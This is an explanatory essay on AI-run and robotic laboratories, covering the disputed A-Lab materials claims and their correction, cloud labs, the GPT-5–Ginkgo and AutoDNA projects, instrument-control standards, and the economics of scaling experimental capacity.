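Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised its X-ray analysis on social media. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a full review, which Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined all 43 reported products, including seven in which the target made up less than half of the sample. They found these problems among the other 36:

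| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Calculated pattern a very poor match for the data | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already in the experimental database | 3 |

Some compounds had several problems, and only one had none.

Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ should have produced a peak at about 21 degrees, but the data did not contain one. The repeating unit was also the size expected of a random mixture. It measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide should measure about 4.203, the value in the A-Lab's file. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

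The barium compound Ba₂ZrSnO₆ is an example of a poor fit. The A-Lab's analysis left many diffraction peaks unexplained, while Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious ones with two leftover starting powders and two known compounds. They also concluded that five lead–antimony compounds the A-Lab reported were probably disordered versions that chemists had already described in the 1980s.

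"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. By its count, the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, and other scientists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The most convincing of the three was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound whose recipe the algorithm had improved.

The critics did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the X-ray patterns from published graphs, and they did not claim that their fits were final. They also could not rule out order in samples such as the tin–antimony one. But they argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims a new compound. If a known compound explains the data equally well, the data give no reason to believe that the new one exists. The A-Lab's software could find a good match for its target without checking whether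 a known compound would match just as well.

### The reply and the correction

Chemistry World (2024) reports that Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", not what the best human could do. That aim is reasonable for a test of automation, but the count of successes depended on the same automated analysis, so weaknesses in the analysis also cast doubt on the count.

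Szymanski and colleagues formally corrected the paper in January 2026, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). In their *Author Correction*, they say that their claims of novelty could be misinterpreted, and that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science." They changed the title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and revised the results.

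| | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the title | "Novel materials" | "Inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Experiments | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |
| Earlier reports of the targets | None known for 52 of the 58 | Same or closely related compositions reported for many |

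The team removed one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the software's training data had included it by mistake. That left 40 reported successes. The team reanalysed the X-ray patterns for these by hand and judged that the A-Lab had been right about 36. For the other four, X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. Independent reviewers checked the reanalysis.

The explanation about novelty is hard to reconcile with the original text, which said that 52 of the targets had no previous synthesis reports "to the best of our knowledge." That claim covered the scientific literature, not just the data given to the software.

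The corrected count of 36 is still far above the critics' three, largely because the two counts use different definitions of success. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version, whereas the critics wanted evidence of the predicted order. The gap also arises because the critics thought that half of their main group had fits too poor to support any conclusion. That group also has 36 compounds, but they are a different set from the 36 in the corrected count.

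The correction is fairly good evidence that the robots often made materials with the intended composition and basic structure. However, it does not identify any compound that was new to science, so no discoveries from those 17 days have been established.

### Was GNoME's list more useful?

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a separate critique of GNoME in 2024. They examined part of its list of 380,000 crystals and reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many of the predictions were known compounds with one element swapped for a similar one. Thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium and actinium, which rules out most practical uses. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the predictions "materials", a word they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use.

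Google responded in 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI* that scientists around the world have already made some of the predicted compounds independently. The original GNoME paper counted 736 of them. Google also says it deliberately used known structures with different elements.

The independent syntheses are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, especially when a discovery came after the system's training data ended. Leeman and colleagues accept this for the three compounds they think the A-Lab made. But the 736 synthesized compounds are only about 0.2% of the 380,000 predictions, and chemists tend to make compounds they expect to work, so these successes are weak evidence about the rest of the list. Leeman and colleagues also found ordered versions of disordered compounds in the small part of the list they examined, and note that the GNoME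 paper doesn't mention compositional disorder. Neither critique shows how common this problem is across all the predictions.

A compound also isn't necessarily useful just because it can be made. A predicted battery material has to conduct ions and survive repeated charging, and GNoME's estimate of its stability gives little information about either.

### Identifying what the robots made

The A-Lab sped up the mixing and heating. Its weak step was characterisation, working out what a sample contains and how its atoms are arranged. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to do this work, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

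If an expert needed two hours to analyse each X-ray pattern, the 353 patterns from the A-Lab's 17 days would take about 18 working weeks. Checking one pattern for each of the 40 reported successes would take two weeks, but mistakes in the other analyses could still affect the experiments, because the software uses each result to choose the next recipe.

Better reasoning could remove part of this delay. Leeman and colleagues reached different conclusions from the same published patterns, so a more capable AI might have noticed the unexplained peaks without a new experiment. It could also have searched the literature for disordered versions of each target. But reasoning cannot recover a difference that is missing from the X-ray data, and in that case the laboratory would need another measurement. Neutrons, for example, scatter from atomic nuclei and can often distinguish metals with similar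 numbers of electrons, but they come from reactors or large accelerators, where researchers have to apply for time. Measuring the proportions of the elements is easier, but gives only an average if the sample is a mixture.

The Berkeley group's newer X-ray software, Dara, tests many combinations of known compounds against each pattern and keeps several explanations if they fit about equally well. This addresses the complaint that the A-Lab looked only for confirmation. Dairaghi reports that the software flags ambiguous results for a human expert, so the hardest samples go back to a person.

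Other laboratories combine different kinds of measurement. In 2024 chemists at the University of Liverpool described mobile robots that analysed each product by mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance before software decided whether to continue with it. Those products were molecules, which are often easier to identify than mixed powders. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, whereas an inorganic solid can look the same after some of its atoms are replaced.

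Confusion about disorder has continued outside Berkeley. Microsoft's crystal-designing model MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound, and chemists made a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, identifies the product as a compound that chemists had reported in 1972, and uses it as an example of how such tools present known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

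By mid-2026 an AI agent was interpreting the A-Lab's results and proposing the next experiments, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The article says the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still have to verify its findings. The team is also installing a furnace system that will follow reactions as they happen. Previously, only the starting powders and the cooled product could be observed. With the new system, the software should be able to identify which intermediate compounds form and when, and adjust a recipe during heating rather than in the next round.

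## What can robotic and remotely operated laboratories do today?

The A-Lab could run around the clock because its robots repeated a few operations on powders. Biologists do a much wider range of work, most of it still by hand. Robots can already carry out most common procedures, but someone has to set them up for each one, which often costs more than doing the work manually.

### Machines that pipette and arms that carry

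A liquid handler is a machine that moves measured amounts of liquid between tubes and plates. Mahajan (2026), in *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, puts the price of a typical one at $40,000 to $100,000 and gives the example of a company testing which of 10,000 compounds kill cancer cells, each at eight concentrations. That takes 80,000 wells. At 15 seconds a well, one person with a simple pipette would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, just to add the compounds. A machine is much faster and spares people the tedium. But the cells still need 48 hours with the compounds, and another four with a chemical that shows which are alive, whether a person or a machine does the pipetting.

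Other machines stain tissue or measure the light from each well of a plate. A person or a robot arm has to carry the plates from one machine to the next. One widely used arm costs $25,000 to $35,000, reaches about 85 cm and lifts 5 kg. A workcell is a group of machines joined by robot arms and scheduling software. Ginkgo Bioworks builds its workcells from carts, each with one instrument, an arm and a length of track, so engineers can combine them in different ways.

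Workcells and closed loops have both existed for years. Drug companies built workcells to screen large collections of compounds, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, and by 2009 a robot called Adam had formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, point out two lasting weaknesses. Most arms are fixed to a bench or rail in a set layout, and people must do a lot of work to calibrate and debug the system for each new kind of experiment.

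Much of that work is spelling out what a trained person does without thinking. For a liquid handler, an engineer has to specify every transfer and the exact position and dimensions of every plate. The engineer also has to find the right speeds and delays for each liquid by trial and error, since thick glycerol behaves very differently from water. Even then, a run can fail because a tip clogs or does not attach.

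### Laboratories for rent

Max Hodak founded Transcriptic in California in 2012 to let scientists order experiments through a website. The company's robots would carry out the experiments, with people doing whatever the robots could not. In July 2014 Transcriptic let outside programmers control its machines directly, and McNulty (2014), in *Transcriptic*, reported that results would take only a couple of days. Hodak compared the service to cloud computing, in which companies rent computers instead of buying them.

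Transcriptic's main argument was that laboratories underuse the robots they own. In a SynBioBeta article, the company said it had seen wealthy laboratories buy $200,000 robots that "would sit idle on the bench after six months of use". The article's author had seen the same thing at Berkeley, where a pipetting machine sat unused for a year and a half. Transcriptic promised in *Low Cost Robotics* that customers would pay only for what they used.

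Sharing a robot lowers its hourly cost. A $200,000 robot that lasts five years costs $40,000 a year. That is $400 an hour if a single laboratory uses it for 100 hours a year, but $10 an hour if a shared facility keeps it busy for 4,000 hours.

Even so, the business grew slowly. Transcriptic merged with a microscopy company to become Strateos, which shut down in 2023, according to Mahajan. Its rival Emerald Cloud Lab has survived and has about 170 employees, but new customers have to contact the company before they can use the lab. When a reporter from The Guardian toured the lab through a camera on a remote-controlled robot, more than 100 instruments were running day and night in 1,400 square metres. A few staff followed on-screen instructions to load them with samples and chemicals.

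In 2021 Carnegie Mellon University announced a $40 million academic cloud laboratory, developed with Emerald. Ginkgo runs a cloud laboratory in Boston and sells its carts, mainly to large companies that already run thousands of experiments a week.

Automation engineers told Mahajan that the machines have not changed much since Transcriptic's day, so primitive hardware probably did not hold the company back. The investor Shelby Newsad thinks the early companies offered so many kinds of experiment that they never made any one of them easy. Keoni Gandall, who used Transcriptic, had to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to the company, pay to have it moved into a suitable tube, and then write the procedure, so he might as well have done the experiment himself. Another customer, Brian Naughton, found it hard to fix a failed experiment remotely because he could not easily tell his own mistakes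 from the company's.

Customers also had reasons to keep their work in-house. Harvard D3's *Ditch Your Pipettes* warned early on that Transcriptic would have to convince companies that their secrets were safe. One reader of Mahajan's essay says that university laboratories operate separately and often won't share even a bottle of reagent.

Plasmidsaurus, which offers a narrower service, has done much better. It mostly sequences plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Customers post a sample and get back the sequence. A laboratory manager who commented on the essay says the company has completely replaced their university's own sequencing service because it is cheaper and faster.

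Sending samples away still adds delivery time to every round. Two days in the post would add a seventh to the time needed for a 14-day cell culture, but would triple the time needed for a one-day test.

### GPT-5 at Ginkgo

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, is the most detailed account of a language model using a cloud laboratory. It describes the OpenAI and Ginkgo project to make protein more cheaply outside living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each recipe. A program checked that the robots could make each plate and converted the design into commands. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch.

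Only two of 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake filled every well with nothing but glucose and ribose.

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram. The previous best, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, was $698. Jewett called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The project's six rounds took six months, and the article's figure of two months covers only the last three.

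Smith and colleagues say that people mostly just prepared and loaded materials. Their own description shows that people did considerably more:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that ran the robots.
- They changed the stock solutions after GPT-5's notes pointed out that copies of the same recipe were varying by more than 40%. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%.
- They bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.
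- They switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract after the third round.
- They retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes.

The headline cost of $422 a gram comes from those hand-run tubes, where the reactions produce more protein than in the robots' plates, probably because they get more oxygen. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in plates, barely more than the earlier Stanford recipe, which had made about 0.25 in plates. A recipe that cost $430 a gram in tubes made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, but its results there varied a lot. The robots narrowed thousands of recipes down to a few good ones, which people then tested by hand to measure how well they performed.

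It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the Stanford paper. But that was also the first round with the new DNA and the better extract, and Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to all these changes together. One of the final recipes also produced detectable amounts of nine out of 12 other proteins.

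### AutoDNA in Shanghai

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles a longer chain of different operations. The team published its work in Nature on 4 November 2026, according to 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026). In the main demonstration, AutoDNA translated digital data into a sequence of bases, made the DNA, stored it, sequenced it and recovered the data without error. This took 11,382 operations on more than 20 kinds of instrument. People still restocked chemicals and disposable parts and maintained the equipment.

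*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the system works. Several language-model agents divide up the work of searching the literature, planning a procedure, checking which chemicals are in stock, writing and running the code, and examining the results. To make this possible, one agent reads each instrument's manual and turns the instrument's functions into simple commands with plain-language descriptions. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, it creates one command to set the temperature and another to start the reaction.

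When Wu and colleagues asked for a test that detects particular genetic sequences, an agent without these descriptions wrote only an outline that no machine could run. With them, it wrote working code. It also added a step to close the tubes, which nobody had requested, and fixed an error that would have left the instruments measuring empty wells. The results on eight samples agreed with those from a test done by hand.

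AutoDNA also improved a procedure for building DNA one base at a time with an enzyme. Over four rounds, it changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The share of strands that gained each base correctly rose from 93% to 98%. A fifth round, meant to save time, reduced the yield somewhat, so the system stopped.

The final test averaged 97.7% per base, which is comparable to what human scientists had achieved, but the test strand was only eight bases long. At that rate, about 83% of eight-base strands would be correct, but only about 25% of 60-base strands. That can be enough for storing data, because software can recover a message from imperfect copies, but it would be a serious problem for making a gene.

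AutoDNA's scheduling is perhaps more relevant to the experiment bottleneck. It shortens the queues for equipment, though it doesn't speed up the chemistry. By running compatible procedures side by side, it cut the time needed to explore synthesis conditions from about 24 hours to under seven. If an experiment needs a busy heater, the system can rewrite the code to use a free thermal cycler instead.

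Both projects used small volumes of liquid and measurements that a machine can make within a day or so. A third system, described in *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, did too, and it needed three rounds to find an enzyme that made 37% fewer DNA-sequencing errors than a commercial one. These conditions suit robots, so the results are weak evidence of how well robots would work with tissue or live animals.

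### A common way to control instruments

Language models could send commands to cloud laboratories before these projects. *AutoLabs* cites Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4, as an example. But instruments from different manufacturers usually need different commands, so engineers have to write custom software to connect them.

Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) proposes a shared format. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. The company opened a first test version to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026 and plans to make the standard open source.

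ITWeb's *Anthropic’s model allows AI agents to control devices* describes a design in which each instrument has a software driver that accepts basic commands such as "read" and "write". An agent might read an incubator's temperature, then write a new one. Some facts that matter for safety, such as the weight of a robot arm, may be recorded only in a paper manual or known only to an engineer. Users can add these as notes in ordinary language, or have an AI agent interview them. The driver then produces a file that lists what the instrument can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. For long or fast operations, the agent can write a program in advance, so the instrument doesn't have to pause while the agent reasons about each step.

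Anthropic estimates that this cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The estimate would be more convincing if outside laboratories had measured the saving, which they may soon be able to do. Goel's *Anthropic's new AI tool can conduct scientific experiments* lists Carnegie Mellon and the drug company Genentech among the first testers, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Preview Of New Standard Allowing AI Agents To Control Lab* (2026) reports that equipment makers including Tecan and Universal Robots are trying it too.

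The standard works only with devices that software can already control. An agent can't use it to open a freezer with an ordinary handle, and even with a shared command for pipetting, the agent still has to find the right speed for an unfamiliar liquid.

### When is a robot worth programming?

The engineers Mahajan interviewed believe that, with enough time, they could automate nearly everything in an average wet lab. Setting up a new procedure often takes them a few hours, though a very unusual one might take weeks. But most procedures aren't repeated often enough to justify the effort. Biologists run a few procedures thousands of times and a huge number of others only occasionally, which engineers call the long tail. One of Carroll's experiments, for example, required a fresh coconut. Carroll argues that automating the common procedures mainly shifts scientists' time to the rare ones.

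The number of runs needed to recover the cost of setting up a robot is

Break-even runs = set-up cost / (cost of a run by hand − cost of a run by robot)

Mahajan estimates that a moderately complex procedure takes an engineer 40 hours to set up at $100 an hour, or $4,000. If each run costs $50 in labour by hand, or $10 in supervision and machine time by robot, the robot saves $40 a run and recovers the setup cost after 100 runs.

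| Engineer's time | Set-up cost | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $4,000 | 100 |
| 10 hours | $1,000 | 25 |
| 1 hour | $100 | 3 |

A company that screens drugs might reach 100 runs of the same procedure within days, but a researcher who changes the procedure after every few runs would never reach that number. Set-up takes time as well as money. If each result leads to a different kind of experiment, 40 hours of engineering adds a working week to every round. Today's robots are therefore much better at raising throughput than at speeding up a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

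This also helps to explain why so many robots go unused. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* says many systems are underused because their makers optimised them to run one or two workflows very fast. Ginkgo has an interest in making this claim because it sells a more flexible alternative, but the claim matches first-hand accounts from SynBioBeta and Mahajan. Mahajan says that at well-funded biology startups, he often admired a large liquid handler only to hear that nobody really used it. These are anecdotes, and records of how many hours a week such machines run would be better evidence.

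### Could AI remove the set-up cost?

If language models can write the robots' instructions, the break-even point should fall. AutoDNA is good evidence that they can do this for equipment with clear descriptions. The Ginkgo project is less encouraging, because the team chose not to have GPT-5 write the robots' programs, to keep it focused on the recipes.

Automating a procedure also involves testing it. Suppose 30 of the 40 hours are spent on programming and 10 on testing with real liquids. Instant programming would lower the break-even point from 100 runs to 25. To lower it to three, the robot would have to do most of the testing and correction itself. Mahajan thinks a limited version of this is close, in which a robot detects that a tip has not attached properly and tries again.

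A robot that could learn a procedure by watching a video of someone doing it would need hardly any set-up. Medra, which has raised $63 million, is working towards robots that can use instruments designed for people and adapt when something goes wrong. Mahajan suspects fully general laboratory robots are far off, because laboratory work is very different from what most robots learn in training, and many robots still struggle to fold laundry. He admits this view could be out of date within a year.

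Carroll expects robots to take over the long tail of laboratory work at around the same time as skilled manual trades such as plumbing, but he doesn't predict a date. If Bayesian Investor is right that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, the long-tail argument will hold for only a few more years.

AI may help with rare procedures sooner than that by assisting the people who do them. The laboratory manager who praised Plasmidsaurus also reports getting two to three times as much done each week with an AI agent that prepares protocols and writes up notes dictated at the bench. The manager describes laboratory success as 80% preparation, 15% documentation and 5% execution. The productivity gain is one person's impression after two weeks, and the percentages are a rule of thumb. But if the percentages are roughly right, many scientists would gain more from help with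 planning than from a robot that pipettes for them.

Where robots make experiments cheaper, laboratories could use them to check how well drug tests predict effects in patients, as well as to test more candidates. Mahajan suggests taking drugs whose effects in patients are already known and running them through the tests that companies use to choose new drugs. Hardly anyone measures this predictive validity now, because the work is expensive and tedious and leads to neither a patent nor a publication.

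## Can money and robots multiply laboratory capacity?

A laboratory that cannot speed up its experiments can still run more of them by buying more equipment. Some writers on AI expect this to happen on an enormous scale. In their view, if reasoning becomes cheap and experiments become the scarce input, each experiment will be worth more, so investors will pay for more laboratories. They expect AI to run the robots in these laboratories, and robots eventually to build more robots. How much this would speed up science depends on which supplies money can increase, and on whether running more tests at once can replace later rounds of testing.

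### The case for explosive growth

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a detailed case that physical production could grow this way. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from an AI that can do any remote job as well as a person at a competitive cost. He argues that this AI could also control machines, because jobs like mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over 50 years, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

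Binder uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how long a fully automated economy would take to produce a second copy of its own machines and buildings. He estimates about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Even if an automated economy reinvested only half its output, production would double every 20 months.

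His calculation covers industry in general, but laboratories also need buildings, machines, chemicals and electricity. If the supply of all these doubled every year, the number of laboratories could too. Regulation might not prevent this. Forethought's interview summary, *How fast is post AGI growth*, says Binder expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, because competition would make restraint unstable.

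In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill go further and discuss the case for production that doubles every week. They describe three phases, in which AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Nobody has built the last kind of machine, and developing it would itself take experiments.

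Binder has a clever answer to the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. This works for tasks like pipetting, but moving workers can't increase some of the scarcest supplies in medical research, such as patients with a rare lung disease.

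Growth would also start slowly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. At first, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers. Laboratories would have to outbid robot and chip factories for that machinery and labor.

### What investors have paid for so far

Investors and governments have committed a lot of money to automated laboratories but have published much less about how many experiments those laboratories run.

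| Programme | Money | Stated scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | $550 million raised by October 2025 | 235,500 square feet leased | Operating and expanding in December 2026 |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million raised | No figure | Building robotic laboratories |
| Medra | $63 million raised | No figure | Developing general laboratory robots |
| Genesis Mission (US) | No total given | Nearly 300 projects | Under way |
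| Programmable cloud laboratories (US) | Up to $100 million offered in 2025 | A national network | Announced |
| Google DeepMind's UK laboratory | No figure | Hundreds of materials a day | Planned for 2026 |

Lila Sciences, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has raised the most of the three companies, a total of $550 million according to The Pharma Letter's *Lila Sciences* (2025). Lila calls its laboratories "AI Science Factories", though Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* reports that human researchers work in them too. The space Lila leased, according to The Star's *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025), is about 16 times the size of the Emerald cloud laboratory that The Guardian toured. However, the space was for future operations, and floor space is a poor guide to how many experiments a laboratory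 runs.

Brodsky's *The scientific sprint* reports a claim by Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, that the company's AI found new catalysts for making hydrogen in four months, a task that experts had expected to take ten years. This is weak evidence, because the four months is the company's own figure and the ten years is a guess about work that nobody did. A better sign is that Amazon plans to spend up to $100 million on Lila's laboratories after a trial impressed its staff, according to CNA's *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*. That shows a customer thinks the laboratories are worth paying for, but it isn't an independent test of their discoveries.

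Periodic Labs plans to have robots mix powders, make materials and test them, according to Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta’s million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup*. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the startup's founders, led the work on GNoME, DeepMind's network for predicting crystals.

DeepMind plans to open its own materials laboratory. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, said it would open in 2026 and make and analyse hundreds of materials a day. In February 2026 Britain's deputy prime minister still expected it to open that year, according to Swissinfo's *Google DeepMind abrirá en Reino Unido su primer laboratorio de IA*. The planned output is at least ten times the A-Lab's 21 experiments a day, and identifying the products could become the bottleneck. If an expert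 needed two hours to check each material, a laboratory making 300 a day would need 75 full-time experts.

The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme to speed up research with AI, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Some of its work uses existing facilities, such as those at the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California (AZoM, *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission*, 2026). In another project, AI will help researchers learn more from X-ray measurements of catalysts (Caltech, *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission*, 2026). Projects like these may get more out of each experiment without adding laboratories.

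Other governments and companies are paying for equipment more directly. In 2023 Canada awarded the University of Toronto almost C$200 million for self-driving laboratories. Automata, a London company that sells robotic laboratory systems, has raised $45 million and says five of the top drug companies are customers.

Lila, Periodic Labs and Medra have raised about $900 million between them, a large sum for new companies but only about what the United States spends on research and development every nine hours. Investors have also put large amounts into research that needs fewer physical experiments. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in a single round and will begin by automating machine-learning research, according to Inc. Russia. CNA's *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round* covers a company that mainly develops software for designing materials. So capital has not yet flooded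 into wet labs. This doesn't refute Binder, whose forecast applies only once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do.

### What one more experiment costs

Suppose a robotic laboratory has three staff, 2,000 square feet of space, and $2 million of equipment that lasts five years. It runs 100,000 tests a year on cultured cells, then starts working day and night and runs 400,000 a year with the same equipment and staff. The costs below are rough assumptions, chosen to show how the total changes.

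| Cost per test | 100,000 tests a year | 400,000 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | $4 | $1 |
| Space | $2 | $0.50 |
| Staff | $6 | $1.50 |
| Reagents and disposable parts | $5 | $4 |
| Cells | $3 | $3 |
| Total | $20 | $10 |

Running four times as many tests halves the cost of each one. The laboratory spreads the cost of instruments, space and staff over more tests, but each test still uses up reagents and cells. The laboratory can also save on reagents by making each test smaller. A plate with 1,536 wells needs roughly a twentieth as much liquid per well as one with 96.

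If each test instead needed $300 of tissue from patients, cheaper robots would cut its total cost only from $317 to $307. The laboratory also might not be able to get four times as much tissue at any price, since surgeons remove a limited amount and each piece can be used only once. Cells that multiply in a dish are easier to supply, but they may no longer behave as they did in the patient.

The supply of research monkeys, for example, grows slowly even when buyers pay more. China supplied most of the monkeys that American laboratories imported until it stopped exporting them in 2020. Prices rose several-fold, but breeding is slow because a macaque usually has one infant at a time, and the infant takes about four years to mature. In 2023 the US National Academies reported that the shortage was still holding back research. Methods that use fewer monkeys could help sooner than breeding more.

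Large instruments are also slow to expand. An upgrade to SLAC's X-ray laser cost $1.1 billion and took about a decade. It started up in 2023 and was designed to raise the laser's rate from 120 pulses a second to as many as a million. The upgrade lets scientists collect data much faster, but only a few teams can use the laser at once. DeBardeleben adds that access involves preparing specimens and reviewing safety. Automation can reduce that work, but it cannot supply a unique material or repeat an observation that scientists missed.

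Trials for common diseases have room to recruit more patients. About 7% of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial, so recruitment could grow several-fold before patients ran out. For rare diseases, the number of patients is a firmer limit. If 1,000 people have a disease and each year-long trial needs 100 of them, researchers can test at most ten drugs a year. If AI designed 200 promising drugs, testing them all would take at least 20 years.

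### Trading width for rounds

More capacity doesn't automatically make a project faster. If each round of tests depends on the results of the previous one, ten 14-day rounds take 140 days whether each round holds 100 tests or 10,000. At $10 a test, the larger project costs $1 million instead of $10,000. The extra tests might find a better candidate, but they help little if they predict the real outcome badly.

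The extra tests save time only if they reduce the number of rounds. The laboratory can do this by testing later steps in advance, under every choice it might make at the earlier ones. Suppose a procedure has five steps with three options each, and the best option at each step depends on the earlier choices. A laboratory that settles one step per round needs 15 tests and 70 days. If it tests every combination at once, it needs 3⁵ = 243 tests but finishes in 14 days.

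It can also combine a few steps at a time:

Total tests = number of rounds × options^(steps per round)

This is what happens in a ten-step project with three options at each step.

| Steps per round | Rounds | Total tests | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 140 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 70 |
| 5 | 2 | 486 | 28 |
| 10 | 1 | 59,049 | 14 |

Cutting the project from 140 days to 70 takes only 15 extra tests, but cutting it from 28 days to 14 takes more than 58,000. The number of tests also rises quickly with the number of options at each step. With ten options, combining two steps at a time takes 500 tests in total, and combining five takes 200,000.

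Better reasoning makes this strategy more affordable. If AI could rule out one of the three options at every step, five steps would have 32 branches instead of 243. But if each of those judgements had a 5% chance of discarding the best option, the best branch would survive all five steps only 77% of the time.

The strategy works only when researchers can list the branches beforehand and test each one without waiting for an earlier result. A team cannot plan experiments on an unexpected gene until it has discovered that gene. Some steps also have to happen in order. For example, a mouse must grow up before it can breed.

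A large round of experiments can also disappoint if most of them share a flaw, as happened in a chemistry project by Google and the company Molecule.one. Its AI system proposed a new reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule. The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour, according to Псковская Лента Новостей's *ИИ и роботизированная лаборатория за месяц открыли новую химическую реакцию*, and chemists then adjusted the plan. Nearly all the experiments contained the same two ingredients, which turned out to be incompatible. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that neither the chemists nor the AI noticed the problem beforehand.

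One experiment left out the problematic ingredient, and it worked. The team used it to plan a second round, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and then a third, in which six of seven did. The project took a month. Running hundreds of tests helped because one happened to be different. But most of the others tested variations on the same mistake, so the first round explored far fewer alternatives than its size suggested. DeBardeleben recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest. Here, that could have meant a few dozen tests with different ingredients.

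### How fast could capacity double?

Experimental capacity has sometimes grown very fast. Zachary Stephens and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the amount of DNA sequence data had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade. Drug screening also grew quickly in its early years. Pfizer went from testing 800 compounds a week in 1986 to 7,200 in 1989, according to a history by two of its scientists.

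Robot production is a closer guide to how fast factories can multiply equipment. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, estimate that manufacturers made 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that output is doubling only about every eight years. They looked at how quickly factories have responded to sudden demand, such as for tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. If robots became useful enough to cause a similar rush, they calculate that output of established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months.

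| What grows | Doubling time | Main reason for the growth |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence data, about 2005–2015 | 7 months | New types of sequencing machine |
| Compounds screened at Pfizer, 1986–1989 | 11 months | Small tests on 96-well plates |
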